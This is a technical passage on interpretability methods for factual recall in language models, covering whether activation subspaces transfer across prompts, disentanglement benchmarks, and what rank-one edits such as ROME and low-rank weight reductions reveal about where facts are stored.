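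A failed transfer is hard to interpret without two more swaps in the new prompt. The first swaps the full state to check that the layer and token position still suit the prompt. The second uses a new subspace, fitted to the new kind of prompt at the same layer and position. If the new subspace works and the frozen one doesn't, the model carries the city along different directions in that kind of prompt.

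The source prompt can use either the old wording or the new one. A source in the new wording tests whether the directions matter there, and a source in the old wording also tests whether the values along them mean the same thing in both. In the earlier four-prompt example, with a direction tilted 10 degrees from the answer axis, swapping from the Eiffel question into the Colosseum question moves the logit difference from −3 to about +2.8, close to the full effect of +3. With the same tilt, the earlier swap from a question into a statement gave a result far from the full effect, because the direction also picked up the difference in format.

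### New templates

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether function vectors transfer between prompt templates. A function vector is the average difference between the last token's state after correct examples of a task and after incorrect ones. Adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. Nadaf built these vectors for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eight templates per task. For capitals, the templates included "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =".

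In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for capitals gave 66.5% accuracy in its own template and an average of 63.2% in the other seven. For plurals, accuracy rose from 84.5% in the vector's own template to 88.7% in the others, while for English-to-Spanish translation it fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. Transfer between two templates of the same style, such as two questions, was no better than transfer between templates of different styles in any of the models.

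This result supports transfer across wordings, but only for relations. The same vector works for France and Japan, so it makes the model name a capital, while the rest of the network supplies the link between France and Paris. Nadaf also reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, which is a more lenient test than one with both fixed in advance. Some of the answers would have been correct without the vector. Steering raised accuracy over the unsteered prompts by an average of 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model.

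Nadaf also checked whether similar vectors transfer better. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. As with the earlier stability checks, measuring the angle between two subspaces can't replace running the swaps.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the difference arises because a filled-in answer changes the token at which the state is taken. But all seven types had similar average effects, and for many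 pairs of types, the effects across behaviours correlated above 0.8.

The agreement was much weaker for individual questions, where some pairs of prompt types were negatively correlated. Overall, about a third of the questions moved in the wrong direction. For facts, this means two subspaces with the same success rate may succeed on different landmarks, and finding an equally good direction in a new template doesn't show that the old one works there.

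### Why the same component may need different directions

A frozen subspace can fail in a new template even when the same parts of the model produce the answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the two-name task described earlier. For each prompt, the method identifies why an attention head attends to a particular token. It splits the outputs of earlier components along the singular directions of the head's query-key matrix, then removes the most important pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. Most of the resulting signals used a single singular direction.

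The prompts used 15 wordings and two name orders, as in "Mary and John … John gave" and "John and Mary … John gave". In GPT-2 Small, the traced circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of smaller clusters that followed the wording. So the same paraphrase can change the circuit much more in one model than in another.

One of GPT-2's name-copying heads, in layer 9, appeared in both clusters, but the signals it received in each were very different and had a negative cosine similarity. When the recipient came second, the signal seemed to mark "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, it seemed to reflect more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best. The difference in direction doesn't depend on them, though, and is enough to make a subspace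 from one order fail in the other. These names were in the prompt, and a fact learned in training may behave differently.

*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024), a LessWrong post, describes an informal experiment on whether each text has its own subspace. For each text, tailcalled pooled the vectors from every layer and token and took their SVD, then restricted each layer's output to the top directions, adding more until the model gave the text as high a probability as it did without the restriction. A short passage about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 directions. Across four texts, the subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones of the same sizes. In a run with 1,291 generated texts, every direction belonged to the subspaces of roughly half the texts or more.

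tailcalled presents this as a null result from a few days' work and suggests that pooling the layers may have hidden some structure. The subspaces were also far too large to settle anything about a few directions. Two random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions would already share the equivalent of about 870. What the post does illustrate is that the strongest directions of a text, taken in bulk, needn't be specific to its subject.

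### New answer formats

With lettered options, a swap can favour the city or the letter that stood for it. Two letterings separate these if their effects add. Let $M$ be the push toward Paris and $L$ the push toward the letter that stood for Paris in the original prompts. The total push toward Paris is $M + L$ with the original letters and $M - L$ after the letters of Paris and Rome change places. If the two results are $+4$ and $-1$, then

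$$M = \frac{4 + (-1)}{2} = 1.5, \qquad L = \frac{4 - (-1)}{2} = 2.5$$

Most of the original effect came from the letter, although the first result alone looked like a success.

Gao and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, on the judgements of social behaviour described earlier. The earlier figures came from one reassignment of the letters A, B and C. Across all five possible reassignments, the push toward the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push toward the intended judgement ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

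They then varied the labels and the order of the rows, which gave 108 combinations for each vector and test pair. A vector built to favour C also favoured Z when the labels were X, Y and Z, and 3 when they were numbers, even if that label had moved to a different row. The vector therefore seems to carry something like "the third label", which is more abstract than a letter but still isn't the judgement. It would pass a test that changed the labels but kept the rows in the same order.

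The label effect appeared mainly in the later layers. The gradient subspace that retained most of it had between 2 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model. So a small subspace with a strong, repeatable effect may be where the model prepares its choice of label. It is therefore worth repeating a lettered test at an earlier layer, if the full-state swap works there.

The result varied with the task. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors again favoured the label on average, though in Qwen they favoured the meaning. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges whether an action is bad, acceptable or good, the average effect favoured the meaning. None of these tasks is factual recall. The results show that the answer format can account for a steering effect, but not that it usually does, so each factual subspace needs its own test.

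### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Asking about another relation tests whether the subspace affects only the intended fact. The standard version of this test comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering five types of entity, including 3,552 cities. Each city has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The source prompt can ask about any of these attributes or none, as in "Tokyo is a large city". If a subspace carries the continent, replacing Paris's component in that subspace with Tokyo's should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

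Their two scores translate directly to the landmarks:

- Cause is the share of swaps in location questions after which the model gives the source's city.
- Iso is the share of swaps in other questions after which the model keeps the target's own answer, averaged over the other attributes.

The combined score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}}{2}$$

If a subspace changes the city in 80% of location questions and preserves the answer in 95% of the others, it scores 0.875. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. A perfect full-state swap at the subject's last token also scores 0.5, because it changes every attribute. A combined score of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that an intervention isolates the city, and Cause and Iso should be reported separately.

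*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, continues the test with the country, continent and language of cities. Half of its target prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another. *MIB* reports that the full-state baseline fails because it also changes the other attributes, while learned features could separate the attributes to some extent. In earlier tests, the full-state swap was the standard for a subspace swap to match. Here a subspace swap should do better, because the purpose is to leave most of the state's effects unchanged.

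In Llama2-7B, the most successful method in the original benchmark was a version of DAS trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others. It outperformed a PCA-based method, the one most similar to using the top singular directions. The PCA-based method trained a classifier to predict the attribute and kept the components with large classifier weights, rather than those that explained the most variance.

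When testing a single fact, perfect isolation may be the wrong goal because some attributes follow from others. If the Colosseum's city becomes Paris, a model that derives the country from the city should also change its answer for the country from Italy to France. The opening year is a better control because it doesn't follow from the city. Huang and colleagues also include latitude and longitude, which are useful because both answers are numbers of the same kind, so a subspace that carries only the type of answer can't separate them.

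The token position also matters. At the last token of "The Colosseum opened in the year", the state may contain no information about the city. If so, the source and target hardly differ along the city subspace, and the swap preserves the year only because it barely changes the state. Measuring the size of the swapped difference detects this problem. The test is stricter at the subject's last token. If both prompts begin with the landmark, the state there is the same for both questions, so the same edit must change the location without changing the year.

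### How much of a response carries over to another relation

Counts of changed answers don't show how closely a transferred change resembles what the model would have done by itself. Chen and colleagues measured this by making the corresponding change in the prompt as well. A version of their test with the landmarks would go as follows:

1. Run a question about the opening year, once with the Colosseum and once with the Eiffel Tower. Save the states halfway through the layers and subtract.
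2. Do the same with a second question about the opening year, and average the two changes, giving more weight to the question whose state is more similar to the target's.
3. Add the result to the states of a location question about the Colosseum and run the remaining layers.
4. Separately, replace the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower in the text of the location question, and compare the two effects.

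For the location question, the score is the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "1889", the new entity's two answers. For the opening-year question, the order is reversed. If replacing the landmark in the text changes the score by $d$ and the transferred change predicts $\hat d$, the error is $|\hat d - d|$. The baseline predicts no change, so its error is $|d|$.

The questions came from ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions. One example replaced the software library SLIB with JDeveloper and compared the developer, Oracle Corporation, with the programming language, Java. In the main test on 140 target questions, the transferred changes removed 45% of the error from predicting no change in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 22% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with the 49% already mentioned for Llama-3.2-1B. The Qwen and Llama results also beat two other predictions. One used the change from a different pair of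 entities, and the other copied the source question's changes in output scores without running the target's later layers. Gemma passed only one of the three comparisons.

Much of Gemma's weakness came from the original protocol leaving out the special start token that Gemma normally receives before the text. After Chen and colleagues restored it, the transferred changes removed 58% to 68% of the error across three sets of entities and passed every comparison. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the token also made the true changes larger. Still, the result shows that a representation that seems tied to one prompt may only reflect an input format the model doesn't normally receive.

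The transfer was less reliable on new entities. In Qwen and Llama models of both sizes, it removed 38% to 51% of the error across the three sets without a start token. On the last set, though, the small models' improvement over predicting no change was no longer statistically significant.

### Separating the shared change from the relation's own change

The two questions about a landmark can respond to a replacement in a similar way, and a transfer may reproduce only this common part. Let $d_1$ be the change in the location question's score and $d_2$ the change in the opening-year question's score. Because the two scores put the answers in opposite order, a shift toward "Paris" in both questions raises the first and lowers the second. Chen and colleagues therefore define

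$$s = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

The quantity $s$ measures how far each question moves toward its own answer, since the shared shift cancels out. In $h$, the relation-specific shift cancels out instead, leaving how far both questions move toward "Paris".

Take $d_1 = 3$ and $d_2 = -1$, and suppose the transferred changes predict $2.4$ and $-2.0$.

| | True | Predicted | Error | No-change error | Error removed |
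|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location question, $d_1$ | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 80% |
| Opening-year question, $d_2$ | −1 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0% |
| Both questions | | | 1.6 | 4 | 60% |
| Relation-specific part, $s$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| Shared part, $h$ | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 90% |

The transfer removes 60% of the total error but only 20% of the relation-specific error. It mostly reproduces a general shift toward "Paris", including in the question about the year.

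The small models gave similar results. In the main test, the transferred changes lowered the relation-specific error by 8.7% in Qwen but raised it by 11.4% in Llama, as mentioned earlier. Without the start token or a chat format, none of the small models had a confidence interval entirely above zero for this reduction in any of the three sets. The shared error fell by 34% to 62% in the main set.

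Larger models did better. Qwen2.5-7B's relation-specific error fell by 50.2% in the main set. On the two new sets, the reduction was 34% to 36% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with −9% to 5% when the change came from a different pair of entities. Both models passed a planned test on the first new set, but only Llama-3.1-8B passed on the second. Using chat format turned the small Llama model's increase into a 40.7% reduction. So the relation-specific part can transfer, but the study doesn't show that it does so reliably.

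Another experiment helps explain how the subspace might work in other prompts. Chen and colleagues took changes from neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X" and added the same change to both questions at the entity's tokens. Because the change was identical, any shift toward each question's own answer had to come from how the model's later layers used it when processing that question. The relation-specific error fell in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and the neutral changes worked better than both random changes and changes from other entities. This fits the account of recall in which the subject's token holds several attributes and the question determines which one is recalled.

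These results limit what one should expect of a low-rank subspace, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. They moved whole state changes at many tokens, with a separate change for each replacement. The closest they came to a low-rank intervention was a comparison with single vectors. They tried 90 ways of reducing a change to one vector, chose the best for each model on one set of questions, and tested it on two others. The table shows what share of the no-change error was removed.

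| Model | Best single vector | Changes aligned token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.3% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 42.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.1% | 69.8% |

Using a single vector lost a substantial part of the effect in most models, although the difference for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Part of the loss may come from using the same direction at every token, so several directions or a different vector for each token might preserve more of the effect.

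The scores are also weak evidence of what the model would write. In the small models, the answers being compared often had a combined probability below one in ten thousand. When the models wrote freely after a transferred change, they gave the replaced entity's answer in only 5% to 23% of cases. A frozen Paris subspace could likewise have the right effect on "Paris" and "1889" even if the model writes neither.

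### Attention heads that fail only the transfer test

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a component can appear to carry a computation until its state is moved to another prompt. Quirke studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. He tested each head or group of heads in four ways: whether removing it hurt performance on the task, whether a probe could read the task from it, whether restoring its state restored performance, and whether its state carried the requested computation into another prompt.

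In Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's state at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved this head's state from a problem that required adding times into one that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which looks like a transfer of addition.

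But a control that didn't change the requested computation raised it by 1.338, so the state had evidently carried over something broader about the prompt than the requested computation. Eight heads and groups in the main comparison passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens, but none transferred cleanly. Their effects were close to zero, in the wrong direction, or no larger than those of the controls.

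The second to fifth singular directions of another Qwen head carried information about which item in an ordered list was requested, across numbers, letters and dates. Injecting the part along these directions raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222, but didn't change which answer ranked first in a set of closely balanced prompts. Controls with the same answer but a different computation changed the log-probability about as much. For a factual subspace, the equivalent control would insert a state from a prompt whose answer is also "Paris" but whose relation is different, such as "The capital of France is".

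The negative result has limits. Quirke ran the full transfer test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method detected a known function vector, which raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% in a prompt that left the task open, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Transfer may therefore fail because the target prompt's instruction is too strong, even if the inserted state carries the right content. The study used facts only as a comparison, so it doesn't show that factual subspaces fail in the same way.

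### Other languages and other tasks

Franco, Rohr and colleagues also used their tracing method to compare languages. They ran the two-name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model, and Gemma-2 2B. The same components took part in every language, but many of the signals between them were specific to one language. In mGPT, circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits for closely related languages were also more similar, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

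If factual recall works in a similar way, a subspace fitted on English prompts might work partly in Spanish, because the two languages share some directions but not others. Comparing the frozen English subspace with one fitted on Spanish prompts helps test this. If the frozen subspace has half the effect of the new one, and the full-state swap works equally well in both languages, the simplest explanation is that only some of the directions carry over.

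Another approach is to find directions that don't depend on any particular prompt. For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the Jacobian from that layer to the last layer over a thousand varied prompts and many token positions. Multiplying this average by the output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "France" makes the model, on average across contexts, more disposed to say "France" at some later point.

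The paper's swap exchanges a state's coordinates along two of these directions and leaves everything orthogonal to both unchanged. The swap has rank two, and its directions come from neither the test facts nor their templates. If a prompt about France contains the direction for "France", exchanging it with the one for "Italy" should change the answer to Rome when the question is about the capital, and to Italian when it is about the language. The paper calls this property flexible generalisation, meaning that different operations can use the same content, and reports that language models have it.

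Such a swap replaces the subject, so it is a different test from one for a Paris subspace. Changing several attributes at once counts as success here but as failure in *RAVEL*. A researcher has to say beforehand whether the subspace should carry the landmark or its city. The directions promote the swapped words by construction, so the most informative questions are those with some other answer. The method also covers only single-token words, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

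### Portable, partly portable or prompt-bound

The table applies to a subspace that changed the answer in its original prompts and passed the controls there. It "works" in new prompts if its effect is much larger than that of random subspaces and close to that of a subspace fitted to the new prompts.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Works in new wordings, answer formats and languages; other attributes stay the same | The subspace carries the city | Portable |
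| Works in new wordings and answer formats, but not in other languages | The model carries the city along partly different directions in each language | Partly portable |
| Works in new wordings, but has no effect on lettered options | The subspace carries the city as a word, or the model uses other directions to choose an option | Partly portable |
| Works in every template for some landmarks and fails for others | The subspace covers only some of the facts | Partly portable; name the facts |
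| Changes the city in every prompt, but also the opening year | The subspace carries the landmark's identity | Portable for the landmark, not for the fact |
| Raises "Paris" in every question, including those about the year | The subspace carries a shift common to all the questions | Not specific, so not portable |
| Favours the old letter after the options change places | The subspace carries an answer label | Prompt-bound |
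| Fails in a new template where a newly fitted subspace works | The model uses different directions in each template | Prompt-bound |
| Fails in a new prompt where the full-state swap also fails | The layer or token position is unsuitable, or the input format is wrong | No verdict |

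## What a working subspace shows about where a fact is stored

A portable subspace shows that "Paris" passes through a particular layer and token position, but the weights that link the Eiffel Tower to "Paris" may be in an earlier layer.

In a toy model with four layers, the state at the last token of the landmark's name has two coordinates. The first identifies the landmark and is $+1$ for the Eiffel Tower and $-1$ for the Colosseum. The second represents the city and starts at 0. The MLP in layer 2 adds three times the first coordinate to the second, and the other layers change nothing. The logit difference, Paris minus Rome, equals the final city coordinate, so it is $+3$ for the Eiffel Tower and $-3$ for the Colosseum. The table shows the Colosseum's logit difference after a swap from the Eiffel Tower.

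| Swap made after | Landmark coordinate | City coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | +3 | −3 |
| Layer 2 | −3 | +3 |
| Layer 3 | −3 | +3 |
| Layer 4 | −3 | +3 |

Swapping the city coordinate works after three of the layers, although only layer 2's weights link landmarks to cities. After layer 1, the city coordinate is still 0 in both prompts, but swapping the landmark coordinate works because layer 2 then retrieves the Eiffel Tower's city. A full-state swap works after every layer, so it can't show where the retrieval happens.

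We can separate these cases by repeating the swap while holding the later MLPs at their outputs from the unmodified Colosseum run. The landmark swap after layer 1 now fails because layer 2 still writes "Rome", but the city swap after layer 2 still works because the city has already been retrieved. Meng and colleagues ran a version of this test in GPT-2 XL as part of their causal tracing. When they froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state, restoring a clean state in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention modules didn't produce this difference between layers. This shows that, on average, the middle MLPs do something necessary between the early and late states, but not that a particular fact is stored in a particular matrix.

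### Writing a fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues also tried to test storage directly, by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. To move the Colosseum to Paris, it does the following:

1. Run the name "Colosseum" after 50 short random texts and average the MLP's hidden activation at the name's last token. This average is the key $k$.
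2. Search for an output vector $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP returns it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Colosseum is a" close to what they were.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns $v$ for $k$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over hidden activations $x$ from Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. The column vector determines what the edit writes, and the row vector determines which activations receive it. *ALOE* (2026) calls these the write problem and the address problem. The edit misses rewordings of the question if the address is too narrow and changes other facts if the address is too broad.

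Suppose we edit layer 3 of the toy model, whose MLP has only zeros in its second matrix. Let the key be $(1, 0)$ for the Colosseum and $(0, 1)$ for the Eiffel Tower, and let $C$ be proportional to the identity matrix. To raise the Colosseum's logit difference from $-3$ to $+3$, the MLP has to add 6 to the city coordinate, so the edit changes the weights for that coordinate from $(0, 0)$ to $(6, 0)$. The model now places the Colosseum in Paris, and the Eiffel Tower's logit difference is unchanged. But if the Trevi Fountain has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the edit also adds 3.6 to its city coordinate. This raises its logit difference from $-3$ to $+0.6$, so the model places it in Paris too. ROME's use of $C$ keeps such interference small on average, but as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out, the method doesn't explicitly protect the other facts in the same matrix.

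On 10,000 questions from ZsRE, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so Meng and colleagues relied more on the fact that ROME's edits both carried over to paraphrases and left other subjects mostly unchanged. They took this as evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of them shows that the fact could be stored there, but not that it was stored there before the edit.

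### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best at the layers that causal tracing picks out. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one separately, recording how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around each layer. Then they used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time and measured

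$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model became certain of it.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally use, but the edits still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was $-0.13$ at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

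Nearly all the scores were close to 1, which left little variation for tracing to predict, so the correlation alone could mislead. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning. They varied the task too, for example by erasing the true answer or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much of it unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with noise on the subject.

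Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where the model's activations carry the fact, which is a different question from where editing the weights would be effective. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It had also been useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

The update formula goes a long way toward explaining the result. Multiply the edited matrix by the key and the original weights cancel:

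$$W'k = Wk + (v - Wk) = v$$

The edited MLP returns $v$ for the Colosseum whatever $W$ contained before the edit, even the zeros in the toy model. Whether the answer changes then depends on how the later layers respond to $v$, and the method selects $v$ to make those layers output "Paris".

### From a swap to an edit

Makelov and colleagues connect this to subspace swaps. Let $x_t$ and $x_s$ be the MLP's hidden activations at the subject's last token in the target and source prompts, and let $d$ be a direction of length 1. Swapping along $d$ changes the MLP's output by

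$$\big((x_s - x_t)\cdot d\big)\,Wd$$

A rank-one edit $W' = W + ab^{\top}$ changes the output for the same target by $(b \cdot x_t)\,a$. The two are equal if

$$a = \big((x_s - x_t)\cdot d\big)\,Wd \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \cdot x_t = 1$$

So every swap along one direction of an MLP's hidden activation has a matching rank-one edit. Many vectors $b$ meet the second condition, and ROME uses the one that disturbs other activations least, $C^{-1}x_t / (x_t^{\top}C^{-1}x_t)$.

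The match also holds when the swap works through a dormant direction. In the earlier three-unit network, swapping along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$ raised the output from 1 to 3 by activating the idle unit. Here $a = 2$, and the shortest vector that meets the condition on $b$ is $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The edit changes the output weights from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(1, 2, 2)$, and the network now returns 3 for an input of 1 without any swap. (It also triples every other output, because all the hidden states lie in the same direction.)

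An edit is permanent and acts on every token, whereas a swap acts on only one, so the two might not have matched in a real model. Makelov and colleagues took the swaps they had trained on pairs of facts in GPT2-XL, converted them into edits, and found negligible differences in the answers. The same swaps lost their effect when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Edits that work as well as the swaps therefore exist in MLPs that don't seem to supply the fact.

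Turning an edit into a swap is harder, because a swap along a direction of length 1 can only change the output by a limited amount, and ROME's changes are often larger. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed $d$ to have any length and replaced $x$ with $x - (d \cdot x)\,d$, which has the same effect on the MLP's output as changing $W$ to $W - (Wd)\,d^{\top}$. They then looked for the $d$ that best imitated each ROME edit, and found close matches in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of $d$ that $W$ maps to zero, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

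An edit is supposed to change the model, so a ROME edit can be real even if it works through a pathway the model never used before. But its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the old fact. Makelov and colleagues compared the two interventions only by rewrite score and by how much they changed the MLP's output overall, so the two may not be nearly equivalent in their effects on related facts, such as which country the Colosseum is in.

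### What later editing research has changed

ROME and these replies to it date from 2022 and 2023 and concern GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. ROME's basic method was still in use in 2026, when *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* described the mainstream approach as locating a fact and then editing the second MLP matrix in early layers.

Recent results make it less clear where recall happens. Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models, as described earlier. *SCAN* (2026) traced the contributions of smaller components on the first 1,000 CounterFact cases in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half of the important components were at the last token, and their distribution over the layers peaked in the shallow layers and again in the middle-to-deep layers. This pattern fits retrieval in several steps better than retrieval from a single store.

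In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what an edit does to the old fact. They edited facts with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) and Qwen-2.5 (7B), then trained a mask that sets some entries of the edited matrix to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's other predictions close to the original. They trained a single mask on 3,000 different edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations.

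For ROME, masks that removed 10% to 15% of the matrix made the model prefer the original answer again after 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, compared with at most 1.7% without a mask. The results for MEMIT were similar. Across the two methods, the original model's top prediction also returned in 60% to 78% of cases. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

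They conclude that these methods suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The edited MLP writes an unusually strong signal, later layers attend to it too much, and the original fact never reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for original facts and 0.87 for ROME's replacements, which fits this account. But the edit success rate was 38% with the mask in place, which suggests that some edits can work another way.

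The experiment is good evidence that the old fact remains somewhere in the model, but it doesn't show where. The mask leaves at least 85% of the edited matrix in place and all the other layers untouched, and the fact could be in either. The experiment also gives a reason to expect that an edited model will fail on related questions, since an edit that places the Colosseum in Paris leaves any information the model had about Rome intact.

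### Cutting a weight matrix down to its top directions

In *The Truth Is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra used a method called LASER, which replaces one weight matrix at a time with a low-rank version that keeps the directions with the largest singular values. They searched for the matrix, layer and rank to use on 20% of each dataset, then scored the result on the remaining 80%. In all the cases below, the chosen matrix was an MLP's first matrix, which reads from the residual stream. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 27 in GPT-J and 31 in Llama 2.

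| Dataset | Model | Layer | Directions kept (of 4,096) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 27 | 40 (1%) | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| CounterFact | Llama 2 7B | 28 | 204 (5%) | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| WikidataQA | GPT-J | 27 | 40 (1%) | 51.8% | 65.9% |
| WikidataQA | Llama 2 7B | 27 | 40 (1%) | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| HotPotQA | GPT-J | 27 | 409 (10%) | 19.6% | 19.5% |
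| HotPotQA | Llama 2 7B | 27 | 819 (20%) | 16.5% | 17.2% |

(Sharma and colleagues give the first rank as 4 in one place, but 1% of 4,096 is about 40.)

The gains in GPT-J were large and came mostly from facts that are rare in its training data. On questions that only the reduced model got right, the original tended to answer with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak directions instead, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the strong and weak directions promote conflicting answers, and that this conflict leads the model to output a common word.

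The 40 directions in the first row belong to a weight matrix, not to the hidden states, so the result does not show that they carry GPT-J's facts. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum states may be identical along the strongest direction. LASER also applies the same reduced matrix to every question and token, and it does not reduce the residual stream, so all 4,096 dimensions of the state still reach the next layer.

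The results also don't show that the facts are in the reduced matrix. Sharma and colleagues found that a model could recall more facts with the layer removed completely than with it left at full rank, although the low-rank version was better still. If a model recalls more facts without a layer, that layer can't be the main place where it stores them. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where facts are stored.

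In the compression study by Shihab and colleagues, keeping only the top half of the directions damaged factual recall. This need not contradict LASER, because the study discarded directions of the activations throughout the model, while LASER discards directions of the weights in one late matrix, which is chosen because the change helps.

### Many facts in one matrix

A fact can occupy one direction of the activations while its storage takes up every weight in a matrix. Suppose a small memory has two inputs and one output, the city coordinate. The key is $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(0.8, -0.6)$ for the Colosseum, and the outputs should be $+3$ and $-3$. Multiplying each key by its output and adding the results gives the weights:

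$$W = 3\,(0.6,\ 0.8) - 3\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (-0.6,\ 4.2)$$

This returns the right value for both landmarks. Neither weight is specific to either fact, and setting the first to zero changes both outputs, to $3.36$ and $-2.52$. Yet swapping the single output coordinate exchanges the two cities perfectly.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a 2025 project at Stanford, show how far this sharing can go. They build MLPs that store facts by design, where a fact is a key vector paired with a value vector, such as France with Paris. Picking one value out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a million facts need about 20 million bits. In general, the number of parameters for $F$ facts has to grow at least in proportion to $F \log F$, and their construction achieves this rate when the vectors spread evenly in all directions. It has two parts:

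- An encoder turns each key into a short code, whose length grows in proportion to $\log F$.
- A linear decoder expands the code into a vector close enough to the right value to distinguish it from all the others.

The code can be this short because a random projection into that many dimensions keeps $F$ vectors distinguishable with high probability. Going from a thousand facts to a million doubles $\log F$, so the code only has to double in length, although the number of parameters grows about 2,000-fold.

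For a subspace swap, this means that the directions of the code carry every fact in the MLP. Swapping the codes for France and Italy swaps the answers Paris and Rome, and these two codes differ along a single direction. A researcher who found that direction would have a rank-one subspace that controls the answer, even though the encoder that produces it uses the same weights for all the other facts. The rank of the subspace reflects how many answers the test has to distinguish, not how many weights are involved.

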